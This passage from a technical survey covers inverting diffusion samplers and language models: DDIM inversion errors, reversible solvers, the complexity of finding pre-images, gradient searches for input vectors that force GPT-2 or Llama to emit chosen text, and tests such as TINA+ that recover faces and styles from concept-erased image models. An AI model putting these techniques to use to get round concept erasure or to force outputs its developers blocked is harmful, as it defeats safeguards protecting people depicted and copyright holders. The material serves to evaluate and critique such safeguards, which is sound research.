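which has the unknown vector on both sides. The usual shortcut, *DDIM inversion*, evaluates the network at xᵢ₋₁ instead. This would be exact only if the network made the same estimate at both points. Each step's error also shifts the input to the next step, so errors build up.

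The total error can be large. In the halving sampler with four steps, the correct noise for the output 2 is 5.87. The corresponding shortcut for Euler steps gives 2.72, and running the sampler forward from 2.72 produces 0.93 instead of 2.

Shorter steps reduce the mismatch. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDIM's reconstruction error fell from 0.026 with 10 steps to 0.007 with 100. The encoder and decoder alone produce an error of 0.004. *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026) reports that errors from Euler reversal accumulate most with few steps.

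*Fixed-point correction* keeps the same sampler but solves the equation more accurately. It inserts an estimate of xᵢ into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next estimate, and repeats. In the halving sampler's last step, the estimates are 2, 2.154, 2.166 and then 2.167, which is correct to three decimal places. For an Euler step, the estimates must converge when hL is below 1, because the right-hand side is then a contraction.

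In trained models, extra rounds do not always help. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed 4,498 photographs with SDXL in 50 steps and measured accuracy by PSNR, a logarithmic score on which 10 more points mean a tenth of the squared error. DDIM inversion scored 31.19. One, two and three extra rounds per step raised the score to 33.06, 33.44 and 33.66, but a fourth lowered it to 33.61. The best number of rounds varied from picture to picture. *SteerFlow* (2026) also reports that reconstruction quality fluctuates as the number of rounds increases.

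Chen and colleagues avoid the extra rounds by using the original image, which is known throughout the inversion. If the network's estimate of the clean image were perfect at every step, a simple formula would give xᵢ from xᵢ₋₁ and the original. The estimate is imperfect, so they assume its error is the same as at the previous step, where they can calculate it. Their method scored 33.48 with one network evaluation per step, while using three extra rounds takes four evaluations per step.

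The equation may also have more than one solution. In *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness*, Kim, Yoon and Hong (2026) started the correction from 16 different points for the same image. The resulting vectors nearly solved the equation, but the distances between them were about ten times the remaining error. Kim and colleagues interpret the vectors as distinct approximate solutions, and they do not claim that the exact, continuous process has more than one solution.

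We can use this measurement to check the step-size condition. If two points solve the same Euler equation with an error of e each, they can be at most 2e/(1 − hL) apart, so a gap of 10e requires hL to be at least 0.8. The steps are close to losing injectivity or have already lost it. Kim and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that hL is at most 1 in the search region, but they do not measure it.

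The quality of the result depends heavily on which approximate solution the search finds. On FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight image model, simple reversal scored 19.54 and ordinary fixed-point correction only 15.05, with about 165 network evaluations each. Kim and colleagues' method, which steers the search towards solutions that keep the path from image to noise straight, scored 28.29. Steering towards a random point scored 23.69.

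### Samplers designed to run both ways

Another approach replaces the sampler with one whose steps have an exact algebraic inverse. Wang and colleagues showed that two such samplers, EDICT and BDIA, belong to a family they call BELM, and derived a more accurate member, O-BELM. If z stands for x/α and the steps in σ/α all have length h, O-BELM computes

zᵢ₋₁ = zᵢ₊₁ − 2h·ε(xᵢ).

The network takes only the middle vector as input, so two neighbouring vectors are enough to calculate the next one in either direction without solving an equation. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower values are better.

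| Steps | Reconstruction error, DDIM | Reconstruction error, EDICT, BDIA and O-BELM | FID, DDIM | FID, EDICT | FID, BDIA | FID, O-BELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.004 | 21.44 | 85.77 | 23.96 | 18.19 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 19.45 | 27.17 | 20.39 | 17.92 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 18.93 | 21.30 | 19.38 | 17.96 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 18.83 | 21.13 | 19.21 | 18.19 |

The exact samplers add no measurable error beyond that of the encoder and decoder, even with 10 steps. But they recover noise for their own sampling rule, not for DDIM.

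O-BELM carries two vectors from step to step. It is both injective and surjective as a function from pairs to pairs, whatever the step length. But in ordinary generation, the user supplies one noise vector and the software computes the second from it. A recovered pair may not fit that rule, so a person who can supply only one vector may be unable to reproduce the image exactly.

Exact reversal also makes errors harder to suppress. Consider the equation dy/dt = −y, whose solutions shrink towards zero. With h = 0.1, an Euler step multiplies y, and any error in it, by 0.9. The two-step rule becomes y(next) = y(previous) − 0.2·y(now). It has one solution that is multiplied by about 0.905 at each step, and another that is multiplied by about −1.105, so it grows while alternating in sign. A small error usually contains some of the growing solution, which becomes about 147 times as large in 50 steps.

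Wang and colleagues proved that O-BELM is *zero-stable*, which limits how far errors can grow as the steps become very short. Barancikova, Shmelev and Salvi (2026), in *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing*, point out that this is a weak guarantee. BDIA and O-BELM with equal steps fail a stricter test, which requires that when an equation's exact solution shrinks, the numerical solution also shrinks for some range of step lengths.

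Barancikova and colleagues propose near-reversible solvers called EES instead. Taking one EES step forward and one back leads almost to the starting point, and the error falls rapidly as the steps get shorter. EES reconstructions got worse as the guidance weight rose, while those of exactly reversible solvers hardly changed. The problem was much smaller with a version of Stable Diffusion that its developers had fine-tuned for smoother paths.

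The stability helped when the researchers inverted 140 pictures and regenerated them with unrelated prompts. The two EES solvers scored about 23.6 for how well the results matched the new prompt, compared with 22.2 for BELM, 21.9 for EDICT and 20.8 for BDIA. One exactly reversible solver, a McCallum–Foster method, scored only 11.5, although it had preserved backgrounds best when the edits were small. Such large prompt changes matter for editing, but exact solvers work well for regenerating the original picture, because the prompt can stay the same.

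### Pictures unlike the training images

The theorem implies that a model can produce pictures unlike anything in its training data. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a diffusion model trained only on dog faces. They used DDIM to invert 1,000 pictures from each of several other domains, then ran the sampler forward again.

| Pictures | Mean absolute reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.073 |
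| Human faces | 0.073 |
| Churches | 0.074 |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 |
| Galaxies | 0.067 |
| Simulated radiation fields | 0.077 |

The model reconstructed galaxies slightly better than dogs. Even the simple shortcut therefore finds noise from which the model can approximately reconstruct pictures far from the training set, though this does not confirm that exact pre-images exist.

This ability depends on controlling the noise precisely. When Zhu and colleagues gradually added randomness to the sampler, the reconstructed human faces became more like dogs. Drawing new noise vectors from a normal distribution fitted to the noise recovered from another domain did not prevent this either. The model can reproduce a given human face without having learned to generate new ones.

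### Whether recovered noise looks random

If recovered noise looked like ordinary random noise, the corresponding pictures might turn up in normal use. Zhu and colleagues found that it resembles random noise in some respects. In their model's 196,608 dimensions, two random vectors should be nearly at right angles and about 627 apart. The recovered vectors formed angles between 87.6 and 89.8 degrees and were 607 to 612 apart, so the vectors, including those for dogs, were slightly shorter than random ones.

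A simple linear classifier could also distinguish the noise recovered from pictures of dogs from that of human faces with 97% accuracy, and from that of galaxies with 100%. Zhu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that recovered noise follows a normal distribution, but their lemma applies to pictures with random noise added. Deterministic inversion gives one fixed vector per picture, so the lemma does not establish how those vectors are distributed.

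Staniszewski and colleagues generated pictures from known random noise with seven models, inverted the pictures with DDIM, and compared the recovered noise with the original. For each model, they averaged the 20 strongest correlations between values within small patches. The average was about 0.04 for random noise, between 0.045 and 0.50 for recovered noise, depending on the model, and between 0.64 and 0.96 for finished pictures or latents. The recovered noise also varied too little, especially in plain areas such as sky, where its standard deviation in one model was 0.46 instead of 1.

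The original noise was random, so these patterns come from errors in the inversion. Most of the error in plain areas arose in the first tenth of the inversion steps, which are closest to the finished picture. Similar errors may explain part of the classifier's success in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, so that experiment does not show how unusual the exact pre-images of churches or galaxies are.

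Staniszewski and colleagues removed most of the patterns by replacing the first 4% of the inversion steps with random noise. In DiT, the correlation score fell from 0.16 to 0.04, the level of random noise, while the reconstruction error rose from 0.05 to 0.07. Each random draw gives a different starting vector that leads back to nearly the same picture, so many starting vectors produce a close copy even if only one produces the exact picture.

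## How hard it is to find the input for a chosen text

The surjectivity theorem implies that every sequence of hidden states can be produced by some list of input vectors, but the proof does not construct that list. Finding it may be infeasible in the worst case, though in the language models researchers have tested, gradient descent on the input often finds vectors for a chosen text within minutes.

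### Why Brouwer's theorem gives no search method

For a pre-normalised layer g(x) = x + f(LN(x)), a pre-image of y is a fixed point of F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). If x is a single number, bisection finds a fixed point quickly. F(x) − x is at least zero at the left end of the search interval and at most zero at the right end, so we check its sign at the midpoint and keep the half where the sign changes. Forty halvings narrow an interval of length 18 to less than a ten-billionth.

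In higher dimensions, we can't use a single sign to decide which half to keep. Trying every point on a grid doesn't work either, because even a grid with two points per axis has about 10^867 points in 2,880 dimensions.

This search belongs to a class of problems called *PPAD*, which *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) defines through a puzzle called End of the Line. The puzzle uses a network of one-way arrows in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Such a network consists of separate paths and loops. Every path has two ends, so if we know one end, another must exist. The task is to find another end, using two programs that return the node before and the node after any given node. If each node's label is 300 bits long, there can be about 10^90 nodes, and following the arrows may take impractically long. Nobody knows an efficient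 method that always works, and most researchers believe none exists.

*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains how to turn the search for an approximate fixed point into this puzzle. We divide the region into tiny cells and label each corner by the direction in which F moves it. A path through the cells then leads to a cell where F moves points very little. The puzzle can also be turned into a search for a fixed point. According to *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020), finding Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete, so an efficient method for it would efficiently solve every problem in the class. This is true even for functions on a square, if we demand many digits of precision. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that in high dimensions the problem remains PPAD-hard even if we accept a certain constant error.

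An approximate answer is good enough for an attacker. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) distinguishes a point that F barely moves from a point near a true fixed point. Since F(x) − x equals y − g(x), a point that F moves by 0.01 is an input whose output misses the target by 0.01, whether or not an exact pre-image lies nearby.

The form of a transformer layer does not by itself remove the difficulty if f can be any circuit. We can choose f so that two entries of every fixed point are 0 and 1. After normalisation, f can use the gap between those entries to recover the scale that LayerNorm removed, then reconstruct the other entries and apply any Brouwer function to them. In a real transformer, though, f is a single attention layer or a small MLP, and these hardness results do not cover such restricted functions.

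### Deciding whether a ReLU network is surjective

A stack of pre-normalised layers is always surjective, so only finding a pre-image can be hard. For plain ReLU networks, even deciding whether the network is surjective can be hard. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proved that this problem is NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and a single output number. An efficient method for solving it would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

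The proof first shows that bias terms don't affect whether a network can produce every number. Without them, doubling the input doubles the output, so a network that produces one positive and one negative number can produce them all. Finding an input with a non-zero output is easy, but determining whether another input gives an output of the opposite sign is hard.

For example, a small ReLU network can compute

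|a − b| − |b − c| − |a − c|.

The output |a − b| − |a − c| − |c − b| is never positive, because the distance from a to b is at most the distance from a to c plus the distance from c to b. If we double the first term, the input (1, 0, 0) gives 1 and the input (0, 0, 1) gives −2, so the network becomes surjective. Deciding in general whether a network is surjective includes a graph problem as a special case. In that problem, points are joined by lines with positive and negative weights, and we must decide whether the points can be split into two groups so that the weights of the lines between the groups add up to more than zero. The number of possible splits grows from three for three points to about 6 × 10^29 for a hundred.

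The same proof shows that it is hard to verify that a network's output never exceeds a given limit, even with one hidden layer and one output. Restricting the inputs to a small region does not make this easier.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether having few inputs makes the problem easy depends on the number of layers. Surjectivity is easy to decide at any depth for a network with one input, but with two inputs it is NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited. A single number can encode many choices as its digits, and successive layers can extract them one by one.

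The obvious method is to list the regions in which the network is linear and check each one. A hidden layer of 100 neurons can divide a ten-dimensional input space into about 19 trillion regions. Froese and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about how hard logic problems are, no method can do fundamentally better in all cases.

### Why worst-case hardness protects no particular model

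NP-hardness and PPAD-hardness are properties of infinite families of problems. Under standard assumptions, they imply that no efficient method solves every problem in the family, but many of the problems can still be easy. Any one trained model is a single case. The networks in the proofs have weights that encode puzzles, whereas a language model's weights come from training on text. For the same reason, cryptographers need problems that are hard for randomly generated keys, not just in the worst case.

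The hard networks are difficult to recognise. In the constructions with one hidden layer, each neuron has only a few non-zero weights, all of moderate size. A developer therefore can't assume that a network with small, sparse weights is easy to analyse.

Jiang and Haghtalab add that attackers need to succeed for only some harmful outputs and may have a lot of computing power. They also argue that the many known jailbreaks suggest computational difficulty rarely stops an attack in practice. In those jailbreaks, people found prompts that produce some harmful reply, which is easier than finding an input for one particular output vector.

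If anything, worst-case hardness is a greater problem for the defender than for the attacker. An attacker needs only one input that works, so a search that often fails can still be useful. A developer who wants to prove that a model never produces a certain output has to rule out every input, and a search that finds nothing does not prove that no such input exists.

### One vector for every token in GPT-2

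Gradient descent on the input keeps the model's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusts the input to reduce the difference between the actual and the desired output. It can fail even when some input produces the desired output. The one-number layer g(x) = x − 3x/√(x² + 1) produces the output 2 from only one input, about 4.94. If the search starts at 0, decreasing x raises the output, so the search moves left until it stops at −1.04, where the output has a local maximum of 1.12. If it starts at 3, it reaches 4.94.

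Jiang and Haghtalab tested this kind of search on GPT-2. The output at each position depends only on the vectors at that position and earlier ones, so they could find the input vectors one at a time. Their targets were 20 sentences of 7 to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words. The search found inputs for all 45 targets, taking about 10 seconds per token on an A100 graphics processor.

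The search matched the model's output to the target at each position separately. Jiang and Haghtalab set the input vector at every position, so GPT-2 never took one of its own outputs as input, as it would when responding to a prompt. For a sentence of n tokens, the search could adjust n vectors of 768 numbers each. Specifying one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes less than 16 bits, so the search had far more freedom than it needed to select the right tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab do not report how large the remaining differences between the output and target vectors were, so the result confirms that the outputs decode to the right words but not that the vectors match exactly.

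### One vector for a whole text

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, used gradient descent to find a single vector from which an unmodified model would generate a chosen text. After the search, the model runs as usual. It takes in the vector, picks a token, appends that token to its input and continues.

Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct texts of up to 1,568 tokens from one vector, and strings of random dictionary words of up to 792 tokens. For Pythia-160M, the smallest transformer tested, the limits were 80 and 65 tokens respectively. Each search took between about ten seconds and 20 minutes on an A100.

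These limits depend on how the researchers measured success. They gave the model the correct text up to each point and checked whether it ranked the correct next token first. They counted a length as successful if the model did this for at least 99% of tokens, which allows about 15 errors in 1,568. In free generation, a single error becomes part of the model's input and can make the rest of the text wrong. If there are no errors, the two procedures give the same text, because each correct prediction supplies the correct next input. Kuratov and colleagues stopped a search early when it reached 100%.

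The model could predict part of each text without the vector. In 19th-century and other older books, adding the vector increased the number of correctly predicted tokens by about 1,094 on average. Fewer random words fit in a vector because they are harder to predict, but one vector reduced the model's uncertainty by about as much for random words as for books. The limits for stories published after the models were trained were nearly the same as for the books, so memorised text does not explain the result.

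Models can reconstruct longer texts from more vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reconstructed 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. Kuratov and colleagues also found that the method works in Mamba, a family of language models that don't use attention.

In GPT-2, a single vector is much less effective than one vector per token. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, tried to reconstruct 20 passages averaging 23 tokens and 20 averaging 213, using a single vector for each passage. They succeeded for 11 of the short passages and none of the long ones. With Llama 3.1 8B they reconstructed all 40, and the search averaged about 18 seconds for the short passages. With Llama 3.2 1B it averaged about 70 seconds and failed on five. At least within this family, the larger model was easier to steer. Llama 3.1 8B also reproduced tweets containing hurtful language about minority groups.

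Many different vectors can usually produce the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search for one text from different random starting points, the resulting vectors were often about as far apart as vectors for different texts. Points on the line between two of them produced text with errors. An attacker needs only one of these vectors, so the search may be easier when there are many.

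The vectors may work by overriding the model's usual behaviour rather than by storing the text in a form the model can use. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which added tokens to the target one at a time until reconstruction was perfect, suggests that the vector can steer the model by capturing its attention. Similarly, Sastre and Rosá could not get the model to do anything with the stored text except reproduce it.

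### Two vectors and a single pass

Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed step-by-step generation. They filled the input with one trained vector followed by many copies of a second, ran the model once, and read one token from each position. At the same 99% threshold, Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of natural text or 512 tokens of random words.

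When they used copies of only one vector, the method failed even for two-token texts. They suggest that the model may need a distinct first vector to anchor its attention. Another, simpler obstacle is that Llama uses positions only to compute attention weights. If every input vector is the same, attention averages identical vectors, so the output is the same at every position and the model can only repeat one token. Adding a different first vector solves this because the share of attention it receives can vary between positions.

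The starting point of a search can also matter a lot. When 256 texts had to share one of the two vectors, accuracy averaged 83% to 86% over ten random starts, depending on which vector they shared. Choosing the best start for each text raised accuracy to at least 99%.

| Experiment | Model | Free vectors for a text of n tokens | Does the model read its own output? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
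| Jiang and Haghtalab | GPT-2 | n | No | All 45 targets |
| Sastre and Rosá | GPT-2 | 1 | Yes | 11 of 20 short texts, 0 of 20 long ones |
| Kuratov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | Yes | Up to 1,568 tokens, or 792 for random words |
| Mezentsev and Oseledets | Llama-3.1-8B | 2, one of them repeated | No | Up to 724 tokens, or 512 for random words |

These results are consistent with Theorem B.3, which rules out some pairs of hidden vectors when the software feeds the model's exact output vector back in. In the single-vector experiments, the software instead feeds back the embedding of the chosen token, and the search only requires the right token to score highest, which many hidden states satisfy. One vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, while the hidden states for 1,568 tokens have about 6.4 million. Adjusting one vector therefore can't produce every possible sequence of states,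 but it can produce one in which every state selects the right token.

The surjectivity theorem does not predict this success either, because it assumes a free vector at every position. The evidence that one or two vectors are enough comes from experiments on models with up to eight billion parameters.

### Outputs that need very large inputs

Even when a function is invertible, its inverse can be hard to compute accurately. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first entry of a vector by 10 and the second by 0.01. The output (1, 0) requires the input (0.1, 0), but the output (0, 1) requires (0, 100). An error of 0.001 in the second entry of the target changes the required input by 0.1. The ratio of the largest stretching factor to the smallest, here 1,000, is the matrix's *condition number*.

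Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Inverting Neural Networks*, where they ran classifiers of handwritten digits backwards, layer by layer. They dropped the weakest directions when the condition number exceeded a limit such as 100. This made the calculation stable but the inverse only approximate, so they checked each image by running it through the network. For vision transformers, they searched for an image directly. Except in the simplest network, the images looked like random noise, yet the classifiers gave the chosen digit a probability of at least 90%. These targets were easier to reach than a full hidden state, because a digit classifier has only ten outputs and many images can produce the same ones.

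Jiang and Haghtalab note that trained weight matrices tend to be nearly low-rank, so they have many weak directions. But in a pre-normalised transformer, the residual connection limits how large the required inputs become. If f contributes almost nothing in some direction, the layer passes that part of x on nearly unchanged. Each input vector lies within a fixed distance of the hidden state it has to produce, by the bound behind Theorem B.3, but the input vector may still be much longer than any token's embedding.

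Rounding makes large inputs harder to use. Between 512 and 1,024, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only every fourth whole number, so a search that needs entries of that size can't adjust them finely.

### Why tokens are harder to search than vectors

An ordinary user can enter only tokens, and almost none of these trained vectors is the embedding of a token. A search over free embeddings can move a vector slightly and check whether the output improves, but a search over tokens has to jump from one token's embedding to another. The gradient may not predict the effect of such a jump, because it describes only what happens close to the current point.

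Replacing a trained vector with the nearest token can undo the improvement. Suppose the one-number layer has a vocabulary of three tokens with embeddings 0, 2 and 4, and we want the output −0.3. Gradient descent starting at 2 ends at about 2.48, which gives the right output. The nearest token is the one at 2, where gradient descent started, and its output is −0.68. The token at 0 has an output of 0, which is closer to the target, even though the token is much further from 2.48.

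We can try every three-token prompt, but GPT-2 has about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. Changing one token in a ten-token prompt gives about half a million alternatives, and reaching the best prompt may require several changes that only help in combination.

A token also gives the searcher much less control than a vector. In Fort's experiments on a small model, forcing each token of an exact continuation took about eight prompt tokens, while the single trained vector in Llama-3.1-8B was enough to produce hundreds of random words.

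## What an elicited output shows about the model

The content of a picture or text that a model produces may have come from the input rather than from what the model learned, as when a chatbot repeats a paragraph from its prompt. Surjectivity makes this a general problem. If every output has a pre-image whatever the weights, the existence of an input that produces a certain output is no evidence of what a particular model learned.

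A DDIM sampler can produce every picture even if its network has learned nothing. In the extreme case, the network always estimates the noise as zero, so each step only rescales the current vector. With Stable Diffusion's usual settings, the whole run enlarges the starting vector about 15 times. Every picture therefore has a pre-image, which is a copy of the picture at about 7% of its strength, and the sampler reproduces the picture exactly from that copy.

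### Reconstructing pictures after concept erasure

*Concept erasure* means changing a trained image model so that it stops producing a chosen subject, such as a person's face or an artist's style. Developers usually edit or fine-tune the weights until a prompt that names the subject produces something else. If a model no longer draws a church when prompted with "church", it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may only have lost the connection between the word and the pictures.

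In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) examined versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced by nine erasure methods. The erased subjects were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). For each picture of an erased subject, they used diffusion inversion to compute starting noise, then had the erased model regenerate the picture from it. The regenerated pictures had an average PSNR between 27 and 34 decibels, depending mostly on the subject. The models reproduced smooth surfaces best, and brushstrokes and brickwork worst.

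The original model, with nothing erased, scored almost the same. For churches it reached 28.71, and the erased models reached 28.71 to 28.76. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased models still contain the erased information. But we would see the same numbers if the test measured only how accurately the sampler can run backwards, which erasure hardly affects. Zhu and colleagues' model reconstructed churches about as well as dogs, although it was trained only on dog faces.

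The researchers therefore also asked whether the recovered noise was likely. For a noise vector z with k = 16,384 entries, the negative log-likelihood is

NLL(z) = (k/2)·log(2π) + ‖z‖²/2,

so it depends only on the vector's length. Random draws have an average NLL of about 23,250 and a standard deviation of about 90. The researchers calculated the NLLs of noise recovered from the erased subject (E) and from ordinary photographs (R), compared both with random noise (N), and took the ratio:

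relative distance = distance(E, N) / distance(R, N).

The distance is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one collection of values must shift to match another. A ratio near 1 means that noise for the erased subject is about as unusual as noise for ordinary photographs. Successful erasure should give a high ratio, and the paper's illustrative value is 43. The highest ratio it cites for a real model is 2.49, for parachutes and an erasure method called ESD, although its detailed results give 2.43. The unerased model already has a ratio of 2.17 for parachutes, so little of the ESD ratio is due to erasure.

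Noise can have a low ratio and still not resemble random draws. For ESD and parachutes, the published distances are 386,000 between random draws and the erased subject, 159,100 between random draws and ordinary photographs, and 49,500 between the erased subject and ordinary photographs. These numbers are consistent with being squared distances, because their square roots are 621, 399 and 222, and 399 + 222 = 621. If so, the NLL for a parachute picture is typically about 620 away from that of a random draw, or nearly seven standard deviations, and the gap for an ordinary photograph is more than four standard deviations. The result supports the claim that noise for erased pictures is not much stranger than noise for other pictures, but a random generator would rarely produce either.

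One of the paper's tests shows how much the input can contribute. The researchers cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the scrambled picture in a model from which churches had been erased. The model regenerated it with a PSNR of about 15, compared with 26.3 for the intact church. After the researchers put the patches back in order, a classifier no longer recognised a church, but the picture's similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original's, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Models aren't trained on scrambled churches, so the arrangement of the patches must have come from the input.

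Rusanovsky and colleagues point out that the scrambled picture also needed less likely noise, with an NLL of 23,890 against 23,050 for the intact church. But 23,890 is about 640 from the average for random draws, which is roughly the typical gap for pictures of parachutes, and they count those as likely enough.

The researchers also found at least ten well-separated noise vectors for each picture in a smaller set. They started from unrelated photographs, searched for different latents that the decoder would turn into nearly the same picture, and inverted each latent. The relative distance rose as high as 6.57 for Van Gogh's style, compared with 4.89 in the unerased model. A developer therefore can't make a picture unreachable by redirecting a single noise vector.

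### An untrained network that reconstructs a face

*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for erased subjects that bypasses the prompt. The tester needs the model's weights and a picture of the erased subject. TINA+ computes starting noise for that picture with an empty prompt, and the model regenerates a picture from the noise. A classifier then checks whether the subject is recognisable.

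The table compares TINA+ with the best of five text-based attacks. The averages cover eight erasure methods for each subject. STEREO is a method designed to withstand adversarial prompts.

| Erased subject | Best text-based attack, average | TINA+, average | Best text-based attack on STEREO | TINA+ on STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.5% | 91.7% | 25.4% | 97.5% |
| Van Gogh's style | 46.9% | 66.8% | 0% | 46% |
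| Church | 49.8% | 89.5% | 10% | 78% |
| Garbage truck | 39.3% | 79.3% | 6% | 66% |
| Parachute | 56.8% | 88.5% | 6% | 80% |
| Tench | 32.3% | 75.0% | 2% | 66% |

Every text-based attack failed on the celebrities STEREO had erased, but TINA+ recovered 94% of pictures of Taylor Swift, 64% of Adam Lambert and 46% of Elon Musk.

A control in the same paper casts doubt on simpler versions of the test. Xiang and colleagues replaced the trained network with an untrained one with random weights, then tried to reconstruct 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift. DreamSim measures how different two pictures look to people, and higher values mean less alike.

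| Method on the untrained network | Van Gogh recognised | Van Gogh, DreamSim | Taylor Swift recognised | Taylor Swift, DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDIM inversion | 48% | 0.212 | 86% | 0.164 |
| More accurate inversion (TINA, the earlier version) | 60% | 0.181 | 88% | 0.140 |
| TINA, started from a partly noised picture | 28% | 0.270 | 60% | 0.256 |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0.493 | 0% | 0.625 |

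More accurate inversion made the false positives more frequent. A recognisable reconstruction therefore can't, by itself, show that a model knows a face.

The sampler whose network always returns zero suggests how this happens. An untrained network's estimates probably carry little information about the picture, so inversion mostly shrinks the picture and generation enlarges it again. Xiang and colleagues observed this shrinking in the untrained network, where ‖x‖², which they call the *energy* of a vector, fell during inversion when it should have risen.

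Their energy check compares each vector on the way from picture to noise with what ordinary noising would give. Suppose we mix α times the picture's latent x₀ with σ times random noise in D dimensions, where α² + σ² = 1. The energy of the mixture then has

mean = α²‖x₀‖² + σ²D

variance = 2σ⁴D + 4α²σ²‖x₀‖²

and the score of a vector x is (‖x‖² − mean)/√variance. TINA+ penalises any vector with a score below −10 while it searches. At the noise end, where D is 16,384, this means a length below about 121, compared with 128 for typical noise. The faint copies in the zero-network example score about −90. TINA+ also replaces the first tenth of the inversion with random noise, but the third row of the table shows that this step is not enough without the energy penalty.

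The check removed every false positive on the untrained network while TINA+ still succeeded on most erased models, so training must contribute something to those successes. This doesn't show that the models kept the erased subject, because energy is a single number and a sampler can match its expected value without having learned anything about pictures. For example, take the exact sampler that halves its noise. To produce a latent whose entries have a typical size of 0.5, it needs noise equal to twice the latent, and that noise has a length of 128. The energy matches the expected mean exactly along the whole path, so the score is always zero. This sampler would reconstruct any picture with that energy, even though it has learned only the spread of the numbers in its data.

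An untrained network is also a weak control, because it can't turn noise into any natural picture. An erased version of Stable Diffusion can still draw hair, skin and stone walls. These abilities may be enough to rebuild a particular face or church if the starting noise specifies how to arrange the parts. To rule this out, Xiang and colleagues would have to run TINA+ on a network trained on many pictures but none of the target subject. They report no such test.

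As further evidence, they fed the recovered noise for each of four subjects into a model with that subject erased. The models' internal activations formed a separate cluster for each subject, although the noise vectors did not. But because each subject's noise went into a different model, the clusters may reflect differences between the four models.

### Tests that reveal less of the answer

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things that erasure might do. In *avoidance*, the model can still draw a subject but steers away from it when prompted for it. In *removal*, pictures of the subject become unlikely however someone asks. The paper applies several tests to seven erasure methods, using ten kinds of object and three art styles, and measures the share of pictures in which a classifier recognises the subject.

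| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Trained word | Original model draws first 10 of 50 steps | Extra random noise | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
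| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The tests differ in how much information about the subject they provide. A trained word is a new embedding that the tester optimises on example pictures of the subject. Researchers invented this technique to teach models new subjects, so some of the content may come from the examples. When the original model runs the first ten steps, it begins to lay out a picture of the subject. For STEREO, the success rate rose from 3.2% when the original model ran five steps to 21.2% when it ran ten.

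In a further test, the erased model filled in a masked part of a picture. The classifier still recognised the subject in 62% to 69% of the results, compared with 78% for the unerased model. But it classified the whole picture, including the part the researchers had supplied. Gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of pictures of the subject, scored 61.7% even though little of what it filled in was meaningful.

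Adding extra random noise gives the model the least information about the subject. The prompt names the subject, and the software adds more noise than usual after each step, which lets the sampler depart from its normal path. The noise contains no information about churches, so if a church appears far more often than with the prompt alone, most of its appearance must have come from the weights. For ESD-x the rate rose from 3.6% to 30.7%, which is good evidence that this method mainly teaches the model to avoid the subject. The comparison somewhat favours the noise attack, because Lu and colleagues tried several noise levels and kept the picture that best matched the subject.

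With STEREO, extra noise recovered the subject in only 1.1% of pictures, while TINA+ succeeded for 66% to 80% of the objects tested. The studies used different sets of pictures, but the difference is large and may be because TINA+ starts from the target picture. STEREO may have removed most of what the model needs to generate a church from scratch while leaving it able to rebuild one from detailed instructions. The removal also did damage, since the methods that best resisted the trained word did worst on unrelated subjects.

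### When a model reproduces copyrighted text

People who suspect that a company trained a model on their writing often cite passages the model reproduces as evidence. Jiang and Haghtalab urge caution about this inference, particularly when the inputs are unusual. For example, by searching over free embeddings, they made GPT-2 produce news sentences written years after it was trained.

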